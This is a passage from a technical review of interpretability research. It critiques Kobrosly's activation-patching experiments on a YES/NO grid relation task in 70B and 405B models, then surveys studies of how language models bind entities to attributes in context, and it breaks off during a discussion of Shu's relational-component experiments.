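The remaining paths change the markers without following the clean arrangement, or put the clean arrangement in the wrong place. Kobrosly ran some of these paths with the main set and others in a separate batch, also with 32 prompts and 21 fractions.

| Control | What it does to the corrupt cloud | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-norm noise | Adds random noise as large as the clean-minus-corrupt difference | Any change of that size works |
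| Random rotation | Turns the shape toward a random target | Any rotation works |
| Random Grassmann | Moves toward a random subspace, in one version by a matched angle | Any change of subspace works |
| Random centroid | Shifts the mean as far as the centroid-only path, in a random direction | Any shift of the mean works |
| Permuted shape | Gives the clean shape's vectors to the wrong markers | The set of vectors is enough without the order |
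| Reflected shape | Flips the clean shape along one axis | The orientation does not matter |
| Wrong site | Applies the clean difference, with matched size, to other tokens | The place does not matter |
| Clean shape from another prompt | Inserts that prompt's clean shape at the same markers | The clean shape carries over between prompts |
| Corrupt shape from another prompt | Inserts that prompt's corrupt shape at the same markers | Any donor shape works |

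Equal-norm noise is an easy control to beat. Hidden states in the 70B model have 8,192 dimensions, and in a space that large a random vector is almost perpendicular to any chosen direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.01. Noise therefore barely moves the markers toward their clean states. Random rotation is a stricter control because it keeps the distances between the markers.

Random rotation can also produce partial recovery without supplying any information about the clean arrangement. Turning the cloud away from the corrupt arrangement may erase the corrupt links, so that the model's output favors neither map. Recovery would then be about 0.5 if the clean and corrupt gaps are equal in size and opposite in sign.

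Transferring a clean shape from another prompt is a weaker test than it sounds, because the other prompt's clean grid has the same YES and NO entries. If the answer options come after the grid, the markers' states cannot depend on those options, and the other prompt's clean states may be nearly identical to the target's own. Kobrosly therefore limits the conclusion to transfer within this family of prompts and notes that testing different clean maps would require a new set.

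### Geometry recovery

Behaviour recovery is calculated from the logit gap, as for any patch. Geometry recovery is calculated from the states of the row and column labels. The patch doesn't directly change these states, so any change in them at layer 35 must have come from the patched markers through attention.

The measurement again reduces hidden states to 64 numbers by a fixed random projection. For a redirected row such as A01, it considers two planes, one spanned by the states of A01 and its clean target B01, the other by the states of A01 and its corrupt target B00. The wedge product x ∧ y describes the plane through two vectors by listing the determinants

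xᵢyⱼ − xⱼyᵢ

for every pair of coordinates i < j. In three dimensions there are three of these, and in 64 dimensions there are 2,016. Scaling the list to length 1 removes the area of the parallelogram and keeps only the plane and its orientation. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, give the list (1, 0, 0), while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give (0, 1, 0). The cosine between the two lists is 0, because the planes are perpendicular.

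Kobrosly combines the planes into a contrast between the clean and corrupt targets, averages the contrasts over all redirected rows and obtains one unit vector v for the prompt. Geometry recovery is how far the patch moves this vector toward its clean value:

geometry recovery = [cos(v_patched, v_clean) − cos(v_corrupt, v_clean)] / [1 − cos(v_corrupt, v_clean)]

If the cosine with the clean vector is 0.6 for the corrupt prompt and 0.9 after patching, recovery is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. As with behaviour recovery, the value becomes unstable when the clean and corrupt prompts are close.

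The order of the tokens raises a doubt about what geometry recovery measures. In the grid, the label A01 comes before all the markers in its row, and each column label comes just before its own marker. If the measurement uses the labels' states at their positions in the grid, neither state can reflect the entry that links the two labels. The state of A01 can reflect only earlier rows, and the state of B01 can also reflect earlier cells in its own row, such as the one under B00. Geometry recovery would then partly track the influence of neighbouring entries, although it is defined in terms of the link between A01 and its target.

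A second measurement applies Plücker sign entropy to the YES and NO markers. It averages the entropy difference D for pairs and triples of markers, then rescales the result so that the corrupt prompt scores 0 and the clean prompt scores 1. This connects the steering experiment to the earlier entropy test, but the measurement is coarser because the steering runs are limited to eight tuples, and the entropy of eight signs can take only five values.

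### The coupled score

To summarise a whole path, Kobrosly takes the area under the product of behaviour and geometry recovery:

coupled score = ∫₀¹ behaviour recovery(α) × geometry recovery(α) dα

Kobrosly reports no benchmark for this area, but a few idealised paths supply one.

| Recovery along the path | Coupled score |
|---|---|
| Both rise linearly from 0 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Both jump from 0 to 1 at α = 0.25 | 0.75 |
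| Both jump from 0 to 1 at α = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both jump from 0 to 1 at α = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Behaviour rises linearly, geometry jumps at α = 0.5 | 0.375 |

The score for the linear case is the integral of α², and the score for a jump is the share of the path that remains after it. With 21 fractions and straight lines drawn between them, the linear case scores 0.334. A jump at the midpoint scores 0.475 if the state at 0.5 falls before the jump and 0.525 if it falls after.

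A gradual path therefore scores lower than a sudden one that jumps at the midpoint. Early recovery raises the score, and a high value does not show that the answer tracked the hidden states step by step. A score of 0.4 could come from a jump at α = 0.6 or from two smooth curves that follow α^0.75. Two negative recoveries also multiply to a positive number, so moving both the answer and the geometry the wrong way would increase a path's score.

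Kobrosly also reports the correlation between the two recoveries across the 21 fractions, after averaging each over the prompts. This measures whether they move together, but not how far. If both rose steadily from 0 to 0.1, the correlation would be 1. Another measure sums the probability of the all-off and all-on options along the path, which would show whether the patch is only disrupting the model.

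### No option for a map in between

None of these measures can show whether an intermediate state represents an intermediate map. Suppose the clean and corrupt grids differ in four rows, and a Hamming path has restored two of them. The patched states come from a grid with its own correct description, but the four options describe only the clean map, the corrupt map and the two uniform grids. A logit gap near zero could mean that the model represents the mixed grid accurately and scores the clean and corrupt descriptions as equally wrong, or that it no longer represents the links. Adding a fifth option that describes the mixed grid would help distinguish these cases.

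## What the grid experiment found

Kobrosly's main result is that patching clean marker states into the corrupt prompt restored the clean answer almost completely in both large models. Both models could already do the task. They chose the clean description on all 32 clean prompts. On the corrupt prompts, the 405B model always chose the corrupt description and the 70B model chose it 28 times. The mean logit gap between the two descriptions was 9.2 in the 70B model and 14.6 in the 405B model, large enough to keep the recovery scores stable.

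The table gives behaviour and geometry recovery at the end of each path (α = 1), and the coupled score for the whole path.

| Path | 70B behaviour | 70B geometry | 70B coupled | 405B behaviour | 405B geometry | 405B coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.378 | 0.996 | 0.882 | 0.365 |
| Shape only | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.375 | 0.995 | 0.881 | 0.362 |
| Grassmann shape | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.373 | 0.995 | 0.881 | 0.361 |
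| Procrustes rotation | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.372 | 0.994 | 0.875 | 0.357 |
| Edge dose | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.211 | 0.996 | 0.882 | 0.181 |
| Hamming | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.212 | 0.996 | 0.882 | 0.181 |
| Random rotation | 0.478 | 0.742 | 0.073 | 0.603 | 0.570 | 0.068 |
| Random Grassmann | 0.130 | 0.612 | 0.010 | 0.230 | 0.352 | 0.005 |
| Equal-norm noise | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.023 | −0.027 | 0.000 |
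| Centroid only | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Sampling error is small for the successful paths. The 95% interval for the linear path's behaviour recovery runs from 0.991 to 1.019 in the 70B model and from 0.992 to 1.000 in the 405B model.

Most of the paths in the first six rows end in the same place. The linear, edge-dose and Hamming paths all end on the clean cloud, so at α = 1 they are the same swap. The shape-only path ends on the clean shape around the corrupt centroid, which may be nearly the same cloud. The matching scores at the endpoint therefore amount to roughly one result, not six. What that result means depends on where the patch was made and what the controls exclude.

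### A patch close to the input

Layer 5 is 6% of the way through the 70B model and 4% of the way through the 405B model. Patching this early is nearly the same as retyping the markers that differ, so a model that solves the clean prompt should give the clean answer.

Other patching experiments show the same pattern in early layers. *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The corrupt version changes the second "John" to "Mary". Patching in the clean state at that word in the early layers restores the answer. Around layers 7 and 8 of 12, the effect moves to the final token. Nanda calls the early-layer result "not very surprising", because before the first layer the changed word is the only difference between the prompts.

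Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, found a similar boundary in Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One of their prompts lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for one of the two fields. Patching the name of the requested field in the early layers usually switched the answer. After a certain layer, which varied by task and model, the same patch rarely changed the answer. They changed the question while Kobrosly changes the facts, so the boundary may lie at a different layer in the grid task. But the grid task probably has one too, and layer 5 is early enough to fall before it.

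Restoring the clean state of a corrupted element works less often at deeper layers. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave three models text descriptions of engineering sketches and added noise to the tokens for one line or curve. Where the noise changed a probe's reading of how that element related to another, such as parallel or tangent, they restored the element's clean state at one layer. This brought back the original reading almost every time in the first one or two layers, 75 to 84% of the time at layer 4, and 44 to 58% of the time at the layer where the probe took its reading. Liang and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise had spread to the other element by then.

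The same kind of leakage could explain why geometry recovery stops near 0.9 in the grid. By layer 5, tokens outside the patch have had several layers to absorb information from the corrupt markers, and the patch doesn't remove that information.

Comparing two paths in the grid experiment also suggests that the patch works much like a text edit. Unlike the edge-dose path, the Hamming path uses states from a real intermediate grid, which include any influence that one entry has on another. Yet the two paths' scores differ by no more than 0.002 on every measure, including the correlation between behaviour and geometry. If the markers' states at layer 5 held much information about the map as a whole, the two paths would probably have differed more.

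The steering result still stands, since the model does answer from the patched states instead of the corrupt text. But full recovery would be expected even if layer 5 represented the map only as a list of YES and NO entries. Kobrosly concludes that the effective object is the ordered shape of the marker cloud. One could test that claim against the simpler explanation, that the patch only edits a list of tokens, by running the same paths at layer 0, where the patch is literally a change of input, and comparing the recovery curves. A patch at a later layer that still restored the answer after the markers had taken in information from the rest of the grid would be stronger evidence for a relational state.

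### Order, place and donor

The second batch of controls used the same prompts, layers and path fractions. Its shape-only and clean-donor rows are the successful cases to compare the other rows with. The table's sign readout is the recovery score based on Plücker sign entropy at the markers.

| Patch | 70B behaviour | 70B geometry | 70B sign readout | 405B behaviour | 405B geometry | 405B sign readout |
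|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1.006 | 0.719 | 1.348 | 0.991 | 0.852 | 0.992 |
| Clean shape from another prompt | 1.009 | 0.718 | 1.078 | 0.992 | 0.847 | 1.009 |
| Corrupt shape from another prompt | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.018 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.078 |
| Permuted clean shape | 0.140 | 0.309 | 0.551 | 0.093 | 0.419 | 0.659 |
| Reflected clean shape | 0.004 | −0.032 | 0.096 | 0.005 | −0.004 | 0.170 |
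| Clean difference at the wrong site | −0.096 | −0.003 | −0.310 | −0.040 | 0.016 | 0.434 |

In the wrong-site control, the answer moves slightly in the wrong direction. The clean-minus-corrupt differences therefore push the answer toward the clean description only when they are applied at the tokens that state the links.

The permuted shape restores only 0.140 and 0.093 of the gap, so it matters which marker gets which vector. A random permutation still gives some markers the correct vector by chance, which may explain the small recovery.

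The other controls seem to show that the shape must have the right orientation and come from a clean donor. Kobrosly concludes from them that the patch needs a clean, correctly ordered arrangement at the marker sites. Whether the controls support this conclusion depends on which markers the patch covers.

### Controls that may have changed almost nothing

Kobrosly describes the patched positions as "selected" YES and NO markers. Two details suggest these are the markers that differ between the clean and corrupt prompts. First, a donor shape has to come from a prompt with the same number of markers, which would be unnecessary if every patch covered all 64. Second, the Procrustes path fully restores the answer even though a rotation cannot change the distances between markers. Those distances would differ between the two prompts if the patch also included the unchanged YES entries, because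 a redirected marker is close to them in one prompt and far from them in the other.

The rest of this argument is inferred from the prompt description, and Kobrosly did not measure it. The corrupt grid maps several rows to the same column, so each row probably still has exactly one YES, as in the clean grid.

Take row A01, which points to B01 in the clean grid and B00 in the corrupt one. Let y be the hidden state of a YES and n that of a NO, ignoring position and context for now. The two markers, at B00 and B01, have these clouds:

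corrupt: (y, n)  clean: (n, y)

Both configurations have the centroid (y + n)/2. The corrupt shape is (d, −d) and the clean shape is (−d, d), where d = (y − n)/2, so the clean shape is the corrupt shape with its sign reversed. Adding more redirected rows repeats the pattern.

Several of the results near zero then follow from arithmetic:

- The centroid-only path doesn't move the cloud, because the centroids coincide. The random-centroid control, which shifts the mean equally far in a random direction, doesn't move it either.
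- Reflecting the clean shape along the YES–NO axis turns (−d, d) back into (d, −d), which is the corrupt shape.
- A corrupt shape from another prompt is also (d, −d) if its markers come in the same order, so the patch replaces the corrupt states with near copies.
- The clean and corrupt shapes span the same line, so moving only the subspace changes nothing. The two Grassmann controls that leave out the clean shape recovered less than 0.01 of the gap.

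The real states are more complicated because they also reflect position and context. But each cell has the same position in both prompts, so the clean and corrupt clouds share much of that extra information, and flipping only the YES–NO component would still turn one into the other. The measured recoveries fit this account closely. Reflection gave 0.004 and 0.005, while scrambling the cloud by random rotation gave about 0.5.

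If this account is right, these controls show that the model still gives the corrupt answer when the corrupt entries are left in place. They don't show that the model distinguishes a relational shape from its mirror image, or that clean states are special as donors.

The centroid result is the most affected, since Kobrosly calls the contrast between shape and centroid the strongest mechanistic one. Moving the mean doesn't account for the recovery, but because the two means are nearly equal, the contrast may come more from the design of the grid than from how the model stores links. Even a large shift would be an unpromising way to change the map, because it adds the same vector to every marker. This could push them all toward YES, but it doesn't specify which cells should be YES and which should be NO.

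Shared directions also did badly in the engineering sketches. Liang and colleagues tried to change the models' answers from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding the difference between the two average states. At the highest strength, this worked in 0 to 7% of cases, about as often as adding random directions. The difference between the averages had a real length, unlike the centroid path, so this failure was not guaranteed.

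The control in Pola and Balasubramanian's experiment could not have changed the model's answer. It patches the states at facts that come before the question. The two prompts differ only in the question, and attention doesn't carry information from later tokens to earlier ones, so those states are the same in both runs. Patching replaced them with identical copies, and the flip rate was exactly zero at every layer.

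### Why random rotation gets halfway

Random rotation contains no information about the clean map, but it restores 0.478 of the gap in the 70B model and 0.603 in the 405B model. Noise as large as the full clean-minus-corrupt difference restores only about 0.02, so perturbation size cannot explain the contrast.

The difference probably arises because noise leaves the corrupt entries in place, while a random rotation erases them without writing clean ones. Noise adds a random vector to each marker but keeps the original d or −d, so later layers can still distinguish YES from NO. A random rotation turns d to a new direction nearly perpendicular to the old one, so each marker ends up about midway along the original YES–NO axis.

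Erasure alone would give a recovery of about 0.5 if the clean and corrupt gaps are similar in size, which is roughly what both models show. About half of the linear path's recovery could therefore come from removing the corrupt entries and the rest from supplying the clean ones.

The all-off and all-on descriptions together average less than 1% probability along every path in both models, so random rotation does not scatter the answer across all four options. This doesn't rule out erasure, because the unpatched markers still show a grid with both YES and NO entries, which is enough to reject the two uniform descriptions.

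The results for random rotation also vary widely between prompts. In the 70B model, the interval runs from 0.361 to 0.589, which implies a standard deviation between prompts of about 0.33, compared with 0.04 for the linear path. Recovery must have been well above half the gap on some prompts and well below it on others. Reporting the clean and corrupt logits separately for each prompt would help show whether the rotation ever raises the clean answer's logit or only lowers the corrupt one's.

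### How much the geometry scores add

The model's answer could change without a matching change in the internal arrangement, so the geometry scores are meant as a second line of evidence. They rise along with behaviour in the successful paths, but they also rise in some paths that fail.

A random Grassmann path in the 70B model restores 0.612 of the geometry but only 0.130 of the answer. It also has the highest correlation between behaviour and geometry of any path in that model, 0.918, compared with 0.863 for the linear path. The coupled score is a better measure here, at 0.010, but only because the behaviour score is low. Geometry recovery alone does not reliably show that a path has restored the relation.

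Geometry recovery also differs between the two batches. For the shape-only path in the 70B model, it is 0.895 in the main batch (95% interval 0.888 to 0.902) but 0.719 in the control batch, although the prompts, patch layer and measurement layer were the same. Behaviour recovery is 1.006 in both. Kobrosly sensibly advises comparing geometry values only within a batch, but the size of the shift suggests that the measurement depends on some detail of the run that the interval does not capture. The 405B model's geometry values are closer, at 0.881 and 0.852.

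The sign readout is even less stable. In the main batch, the linear path restores 0.940 of the clean pattern of orientations in the 405B model but only 0.449 in the 70B model. The shape-only and Grassmann shape paths reach 0.560 in the 70B model. Random rotation is close, at 0.387, although it restores less than half as much of the answer. In the control batch, the 70B model's shape-only score rises from 0.560 to 1.348.

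Kobrosly describes 1.348 as an overshoot past the clean pattern, which the formula allows. Still, it is hard to treat a swing from about half to well over the full amount as a property of one intervention. The readout uses the signs of only eight tuples per set, so a few changed signs can change it a lot, particularly if the clean and corrupt prompts began with similar entropies. Permuted shapes also scored 0.551 and 0.659, and in the 405B model a patch at the wrong site scored 0.434 even though it moved the answer slightly backward.

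The link between the two halves of the study is therefore weak in the 70B model and only moderately convincing in the 405B model. In the 405B model, steering succeeds and sign recovery is high, but the value for random rotation is also fairly high (0.788). The earlier test measures tuples of relation arguments in other prompts, while this one measures YES and NO markers. Kobrosly claims only that both tests concern the same class of object, an ordered set of hidden states, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

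### Smooth and stepwise paths

The edge-dose path reaches the same endpoint as the linear path but has a lower coupled score, 0.211 against 0.378 in the 70B model and 0.181 against 0.365 in the 405B model. Kobrosly takes this to mean that smooth paths better preserve the connection between behaviour and geometry. The scores could also differ because the stepwise paths recover later.

If behavioural and geometric recovery both jumped from zero to their final values at the same path fraction, they would be perfectly coupled. The 70B model's coupled score of 0.378 on the linear path would then imply a jump at α = 0.58, and its score of 0.211 on the edge-dose path would imply a jump at α = 0.77. For the 405B model, the jumps would be at 0.58 and 0.79. The actual curves need not be jumps, but the example shows that timing alone could produce the difference in scores between the paths.

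The linear path recovers earlier because it moves every marker at once, so just past the midpoint all of them are closer to their clean states than to their corrupt ones. If later layers treat each marker as whichever entry it resembles more, the whole grid changes at about the same time. At the same fraction of the edge-dose path, a large share of the markers are still completely corrupt, and no answer option describes the resulting mixture.

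Rounding could delay the stepwise path further. With four changed markers, code that rounds down would switch the first marker at α = 0.25 and the last only at α = 1. If both recoveries rose in exact proportion to the number of markers switched, the 70B model's coupled score would be about 0.22, close to the observed 0.211. A low score can therefore arise without any loss of coupling, although this calculation doesn't establish how the code rounds or how many markers each pair has.

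The correlation between behaviour and geometry gives some separate support to Kobrosly's reading. It is lower for edge dose than for the linear path in both models (0.775 against 0.863 in one, and 0.808 against 0.976 in the other). The gap is modest in the 70B model, where random Grassmann motion has a higher correlation than either.

### Transfer to another prompt and to another relation

A clean shape taken from a different prompt works as well as the target's own, with behaviour recovery of 1.009 and 0.992. The states are therefore not tied to one prompt's answer labels or to the corrupt map paired with that prompt.

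However, the donor carries the same identity map that the target needs, which Kobrosly acknowledges as a limit. So the transfer is like copying the right answer from one form to another with identical boxes.

Testing transfer to a different relation would require donors with different clean maps. One donor grid might link each row to the next column, so that A00 goes with B01 and A01 with B02. The experimenter would patch its states into another prompt and check whether the model chose a description of that shifted map over both the identity map and the target's original map. Success would show that the patched states carry the donor's own links, rather than restoring a pattern shared by every clean prompt.

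The donor and target currently have the same names in the same places, so a patch could succeed by matching cells, without any more abstract representation of the map. Changing the labels would test this. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donor prompts that follow the same rule as the target but contain an entirely different random set of tokens. If a patch from such a donor still restores the answer, the information it carries cannot depend on particular tokens. A grid version could keep the identity map but give the donor new row and column names.

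The existing prompts could be used to test varied targets, because the corrupt maps differ between pairs. An experimenter could reverse the patch, starting from the clean prompt and steering toward each corrupt map. This would also test whether the clean marker states are necessary for the clean answer, which patching in the published direction cannot establish.

### Precision, layers and the missing circuit

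Both large models ran with 4-bit weights, which save memory by storing each weight at low precision. Kobrosly lists full-precision replication as future work, which is reasonable because lower precision detectably changes hidden states. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model apart almost perfectly from the first affected layer. The classifier did equally well when the states were scaled to a common length, so the change involves their directions.

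But a detectable change need not affect the answer to this task. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that 8-bit and 4-bit versions had about as many inactive neurons as 16-bit ones. Neither study examined links between items in a prompt. Every path used the same weights, so low precision cannot easily explain why one path works and another fails within the same model. Low precision is a larger concern for the exact geometry values.

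The main results all come from patching layer 5 and measuring geometry at layer 35, with no sweep across layers to show where steering stops working. Kobrosly also did not identify the attention heads or other components that build and use the marker states. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a successful clean-to-corrupt patch locates a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of states that together carry enough information to restore the behaviour. The input words that differ between the clean and corrupt prompts always form such a cross-section, and the layer 5 markers may be only slightly processed versions of those words. Path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen component downstream, could show which parts of the model use the markers.

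The results also come from 32 prompts in one artificial task, with links written out as YES or NO. Ordinary text rarely marks every absent link, and a model may have to combine several sentences to work out a relation. Kobrosly suggests testing less controlled prompts and other model families.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a reply to it. Kobrosly has released the prompts, scripts and row-level results, so readers should be able to check the selected markers, the distance between the centroids and the disagreement between the two batches without rerunning the 405B model.

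## Moving the link between an entity and its attribute

Outside the grid task, ordinary sentences state the links. In the earlier passage, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. To say where Jose lives, a model has to connect Berlin with Jose rather than Sean, and with his home rather than his birthplace. Researchers call this connection "binding". The people are entities, the cities are attributes, and birthplace and home are relations.

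Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds matching vectors, called binding IDs, to the states of an entity and its attribute. In texts where Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, they swapped the IDs on the two countries. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Llama model fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, then found a direction in Llama2-7B that tracks the order of the entities. In one of their texts, the first of seven boxes, Box Z, contains coffee. As they moved Box Z's state along the direction in equal steps, the model's answer changed from coffee to the stone in the second box, then to the map in the third. The answer was still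 the map after the next step, then changed to the string, the watch and the meat in turn, skipping the coat in the fourth box.

### A plane of entities and relations

A single order number can distinguish Sean from Jose but not Jose's birthplace from his home. Dai and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each attribute two numbers, one for the order of its entity and one for the order of its relation. Phoenix is (1, 1), Perm is (1, 2), Austin is (2, 1) and Berlin is (2, 2).

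Each full text has three entities and four relations, which makes twelve attributes. The texts cover five subject areas, including people's cities, people's jobs and the countries where products are made or banned. GPT-4o-mini rewrote lists of facts as 1,000 short stories per area to vary the wording. The models studied were Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Dai and colleagues recorded each attribute's hidden state at layer 15 and applied partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions in which the states vary most closely with entity order and relation order. Two to five directions gave a nearly perfect fit. When plotted along the first two directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with entity order along one axis and relation order along the other. The fit was best in the middle layers, from about 10 to 20.

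As with any readout, the grid shows only that the hidden states contain the numbers, not that the model uses them.

### Moving an attribute across the plane

Let W be the matrix that converts a hidden state h into its coordinates in the plane, and let p be a target point. The update is

h* = h + c Wᵀ(p − Wh)

p − Wh is the step from the current position to the target. Wᵀ converts that step into a change in the full hidden state, and c scales that change. If the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors, c works like the fraction of the path covered. The rest of the hidden state stays the same.

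Dai and colleagues sampled 10,000 target points and applied the update to the attributes in 50 texts. They then asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which give the model one example of a relation and require it to apply that relation to someone else. The model can't answer these questions by matching the wording of the passage.

The resulting map divides the plane into cells, one for each pair of numbers. An attribute's logit peaks near the centre of its own cell and falls smoothly with distance, until a neighbouring attribute's logit exceeds it at the boundary. Some maps lack a few cells, perhaps because two dimensions are too few to separate them all.

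The map is weaker evidence than it looks. As the paper describes the procedure, each measurement moves one attribute and records that attribute's logit on its own question, so the map combines separate experiments for the twelve attributes. The update leaves the state unchanged when the target is its current position and changes it more as the target gets further away. If moving an attribute in any direction lowered its logit, the highest logit at each point would tend to belong to the nearest attribute, and the combined map would still show cells. A more direct test would move Berlin into Austin's cell and check whether the model then names Berlin as Jose's birthplace.

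The appendix gives c as −0.4, but in the printed formula a negative c moves the state away from the target. With Berlin at (2, 2) and a target at (1, 1), the state would end up at (2.4, 2.4) instead of (1.6, 1.6). The code may define the step with the opposite sign. If it doesn't, the boundaries on the map don't show where the moved states were.

A separate control gives firmer evidence that the plane matters. Dai and colleagues added c WᵀWh to each attribute's state, which stretches the grid if W has perpendicular unit rows. In both models, accuracy fell substantially as c grew, but it changed little or not at all when they mapped the same coordinates into a random subspace instead. Stretching keeps the attributes in the same order, so the drop suggests that their exact positions matter too. But a random subspace is as weak a control as the random noise in the grid experiment. A subspace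 that encodes something else about the cities, such as their countries, would be a stronger control.

### Changing the address in the question

Dai and colleagues propose that the model uses points in the plane as addresses. In "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", Perm supplies relation number 2 and Jose supplies entity number 2. The last token combines them into the address (2, 2), which leads to Berlin. If so, changing a number in the question should change the answer even if the passage stays the same.

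They tested this with index-shift steering. They averaged the plane coordinates separately for states with number j and states with number j + 1, and called the difference between the two averages s. They then added c Wᵀs to one token in the question. For "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?", the correct answer is Austin. Shifting the relation number of Phoenix from 1 to 2 should make the model favour Berlin.

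The shift lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the expected answer in all five subject areas. Shifting the entity number at the person's name, or either number at the last token, had the same effect. The results were similar in Qwen3-8B and in the shuffled texts described below.

This result is better evidence for addresses than the map is, because it tests a prediction about which other attribute should gain. Still, Dai and colleagues measured how far the two logits moved, not how often the answer changed. They also chose c by searching between 0.4 and 1.6, so the results are for a tuned intervention. A patch that only evened out the scores could also raise the expected answer. Reporting the logits of the other ten attributes would show whether the expected one gained more than the rest.

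Another of their experiments avoids part of this problem by using a pair of passages. The second passage swaps each person's birthplace and home. The answer to "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" is Berlin in both, but its address is (2, 2) in the first and (2, 1) in the second. They copied the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token, from the second run into the first. A head that carried only the finished answer would leave Berlin's logit roughly unchanged, so a large change suggests that the head carries something like the address. Only a few heads had large effects, and most of those were in the middle layers. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced accuracy much more than doing the same to random heads.

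### Order or meaning

The relation number might reflect where a city appears in the text, when the passage first introduced its relation, or what that relation means. Dai and colleagues tested the first possibility by leaving the first person's facts in place and shuffling or removing facts about the other two. Each relation kept the number it had for the first person, so the number reflects more than a city's place in its sentence. A readout trained on the altered texts predicted the numbers in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit, and one trained on the original texts did about as well on the altered ones. R² was about 0.95 across 13 further patterns in which different people had different sets of relations.

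The test for meaning used passages in which some relations resemble each other. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The states for the first two roles were similar in the plane, and so were those for the last two. When a passage had one liked role and three disliked ones, or the reverse, the states grouped accordingly. A random projection showed the pattern less clearly. The plane seems to reflect meaning as well as order.

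These tests don't fully separate a relation's position from its meaning. In the published examples from the main dataset, relations within a subject area always appear in the same order, with birthplace before home. The first relation there is therefore always birthplace, and shuffling only the later facts doesn't change that. Texts that sometimes introduce home first would be more informative.

Dai and colleagues also argue that the states encode order rather than exact numbers, because the regression could predict 1, 3, 9, 27 almost as well as 1, 2, 3, 4. This is a weak test, because four evenly spaced points on a line already explain 84% of the variation in 1, 3, 9, 27, and extra directions can explain some of the rest.

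Performance varied between areas, whereas a readout trained on texts about cities should work equally well on texts about jobs if the plane recorded only order. Performance improved when Dai and colleagues first added the average difference between the two areas' states. But they define that difference separately for each pair of numbers, so the correction depends on the numbers the readout is supposed to recover. They considered whether this explained the improvement and found only partial support, since the correction alone sometimes predicted the numbers worse than the uncorrected state did. Using one correction for all twelve pairs would be a fairer test.

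Feng and Steinhardt tested transfer more convincingly because they judged it by the model's answers. They erased the binding IDs in texts with three people and three countries, then inserted IDs estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, 80% from one about fruit, and 87% from texts that list all the people before the countries, but only 47% from short biographies. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing.

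### When order is not enough

A model can answer wrongly even when the correct link can be read from its state's position in the plane. Dai and colleagues applied their readout to Tulu-2-13B on passages such as one about a nurse who lives in Singapore and a chief executive who lives in Canada, where the person in Canada is female. From the state at "female", the readout identified the right person in 94% of passages that go against a gender stereotype and 95% of those that fit one. Dai and colleagues estimated from a chart in earlier work that the model, when asked directly, answered correctly for about 56% of the first kind and 100% of the second.

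The method also worked less well on real documents. On Re-DocRED, a dataset of text annotated with relations, the readout did better on the 50 passages most similar to its training examples than on less similar ones.

Longer lists create a different difficulty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and distinguished three ways a model might retrieve an attribute. In one example, the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the donor text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. They copied the last-token state from the donor run into the original run. If that state carries the position "second", the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the answer word, the answer should be "pie".

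In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of it in the middle. There, the name and the direct pointer mattered more, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the indicated position. A model combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the language models' output probabilities. Dai and colleagues found the plane in texts with only three entities, where order is most reliable, so it may be a smaller part of the mechanism in longer texts.

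### One direction with opposite effects

Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, tested smaller models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B) and found that a direction that carries over to new names can still push the answer the wrong way in a new prompt format. Each text gives two facts, such as that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and asks about one of the two people. Either person can have either colour and the question can be about either person, so each pair of names has eight versions.

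Let a and b be +1 or −1 for the two people's colours, and let r be +1 or −1 for the person in the question. Shu splits the hidden state into parts that vary with a, b, r and their products. The part that varies with ab is the shared relational component. It represents whether the two people have the same colour, since ab is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ. It doesn't represent who has which colour, because "Lina red, Niko blue" and "Lina blue, Niko red" both have ab = −1. The component is therefore quite different from the plane in the larger models, and moving along it does not exchange the two links.

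A single direction estimated from 128 pairs of training names accounted for 80 to 89% of the component in 64 new pairs. It generalised less well to new colour words. When matching colours had different names, such as crimson and cherry, the component shrank from 48% to 6% of the colour-related variation in Qwen2.5. In that case, the original direction distinguished matching from differing colours with 50 to 64% accuracy across the three models (chance is 50%). The direction may partly reflect a repeated word rather than a shared colour.

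Shu tested whether the component affects answers by removing it from texts with new names and putting back the direction estimated from the training names. The measure, G, is the logit of the correct colour minus that of the other colour, averaged over the four versions in which the colours differ. The table shows how much closer this direction brought G to its original value than two alternatives did.

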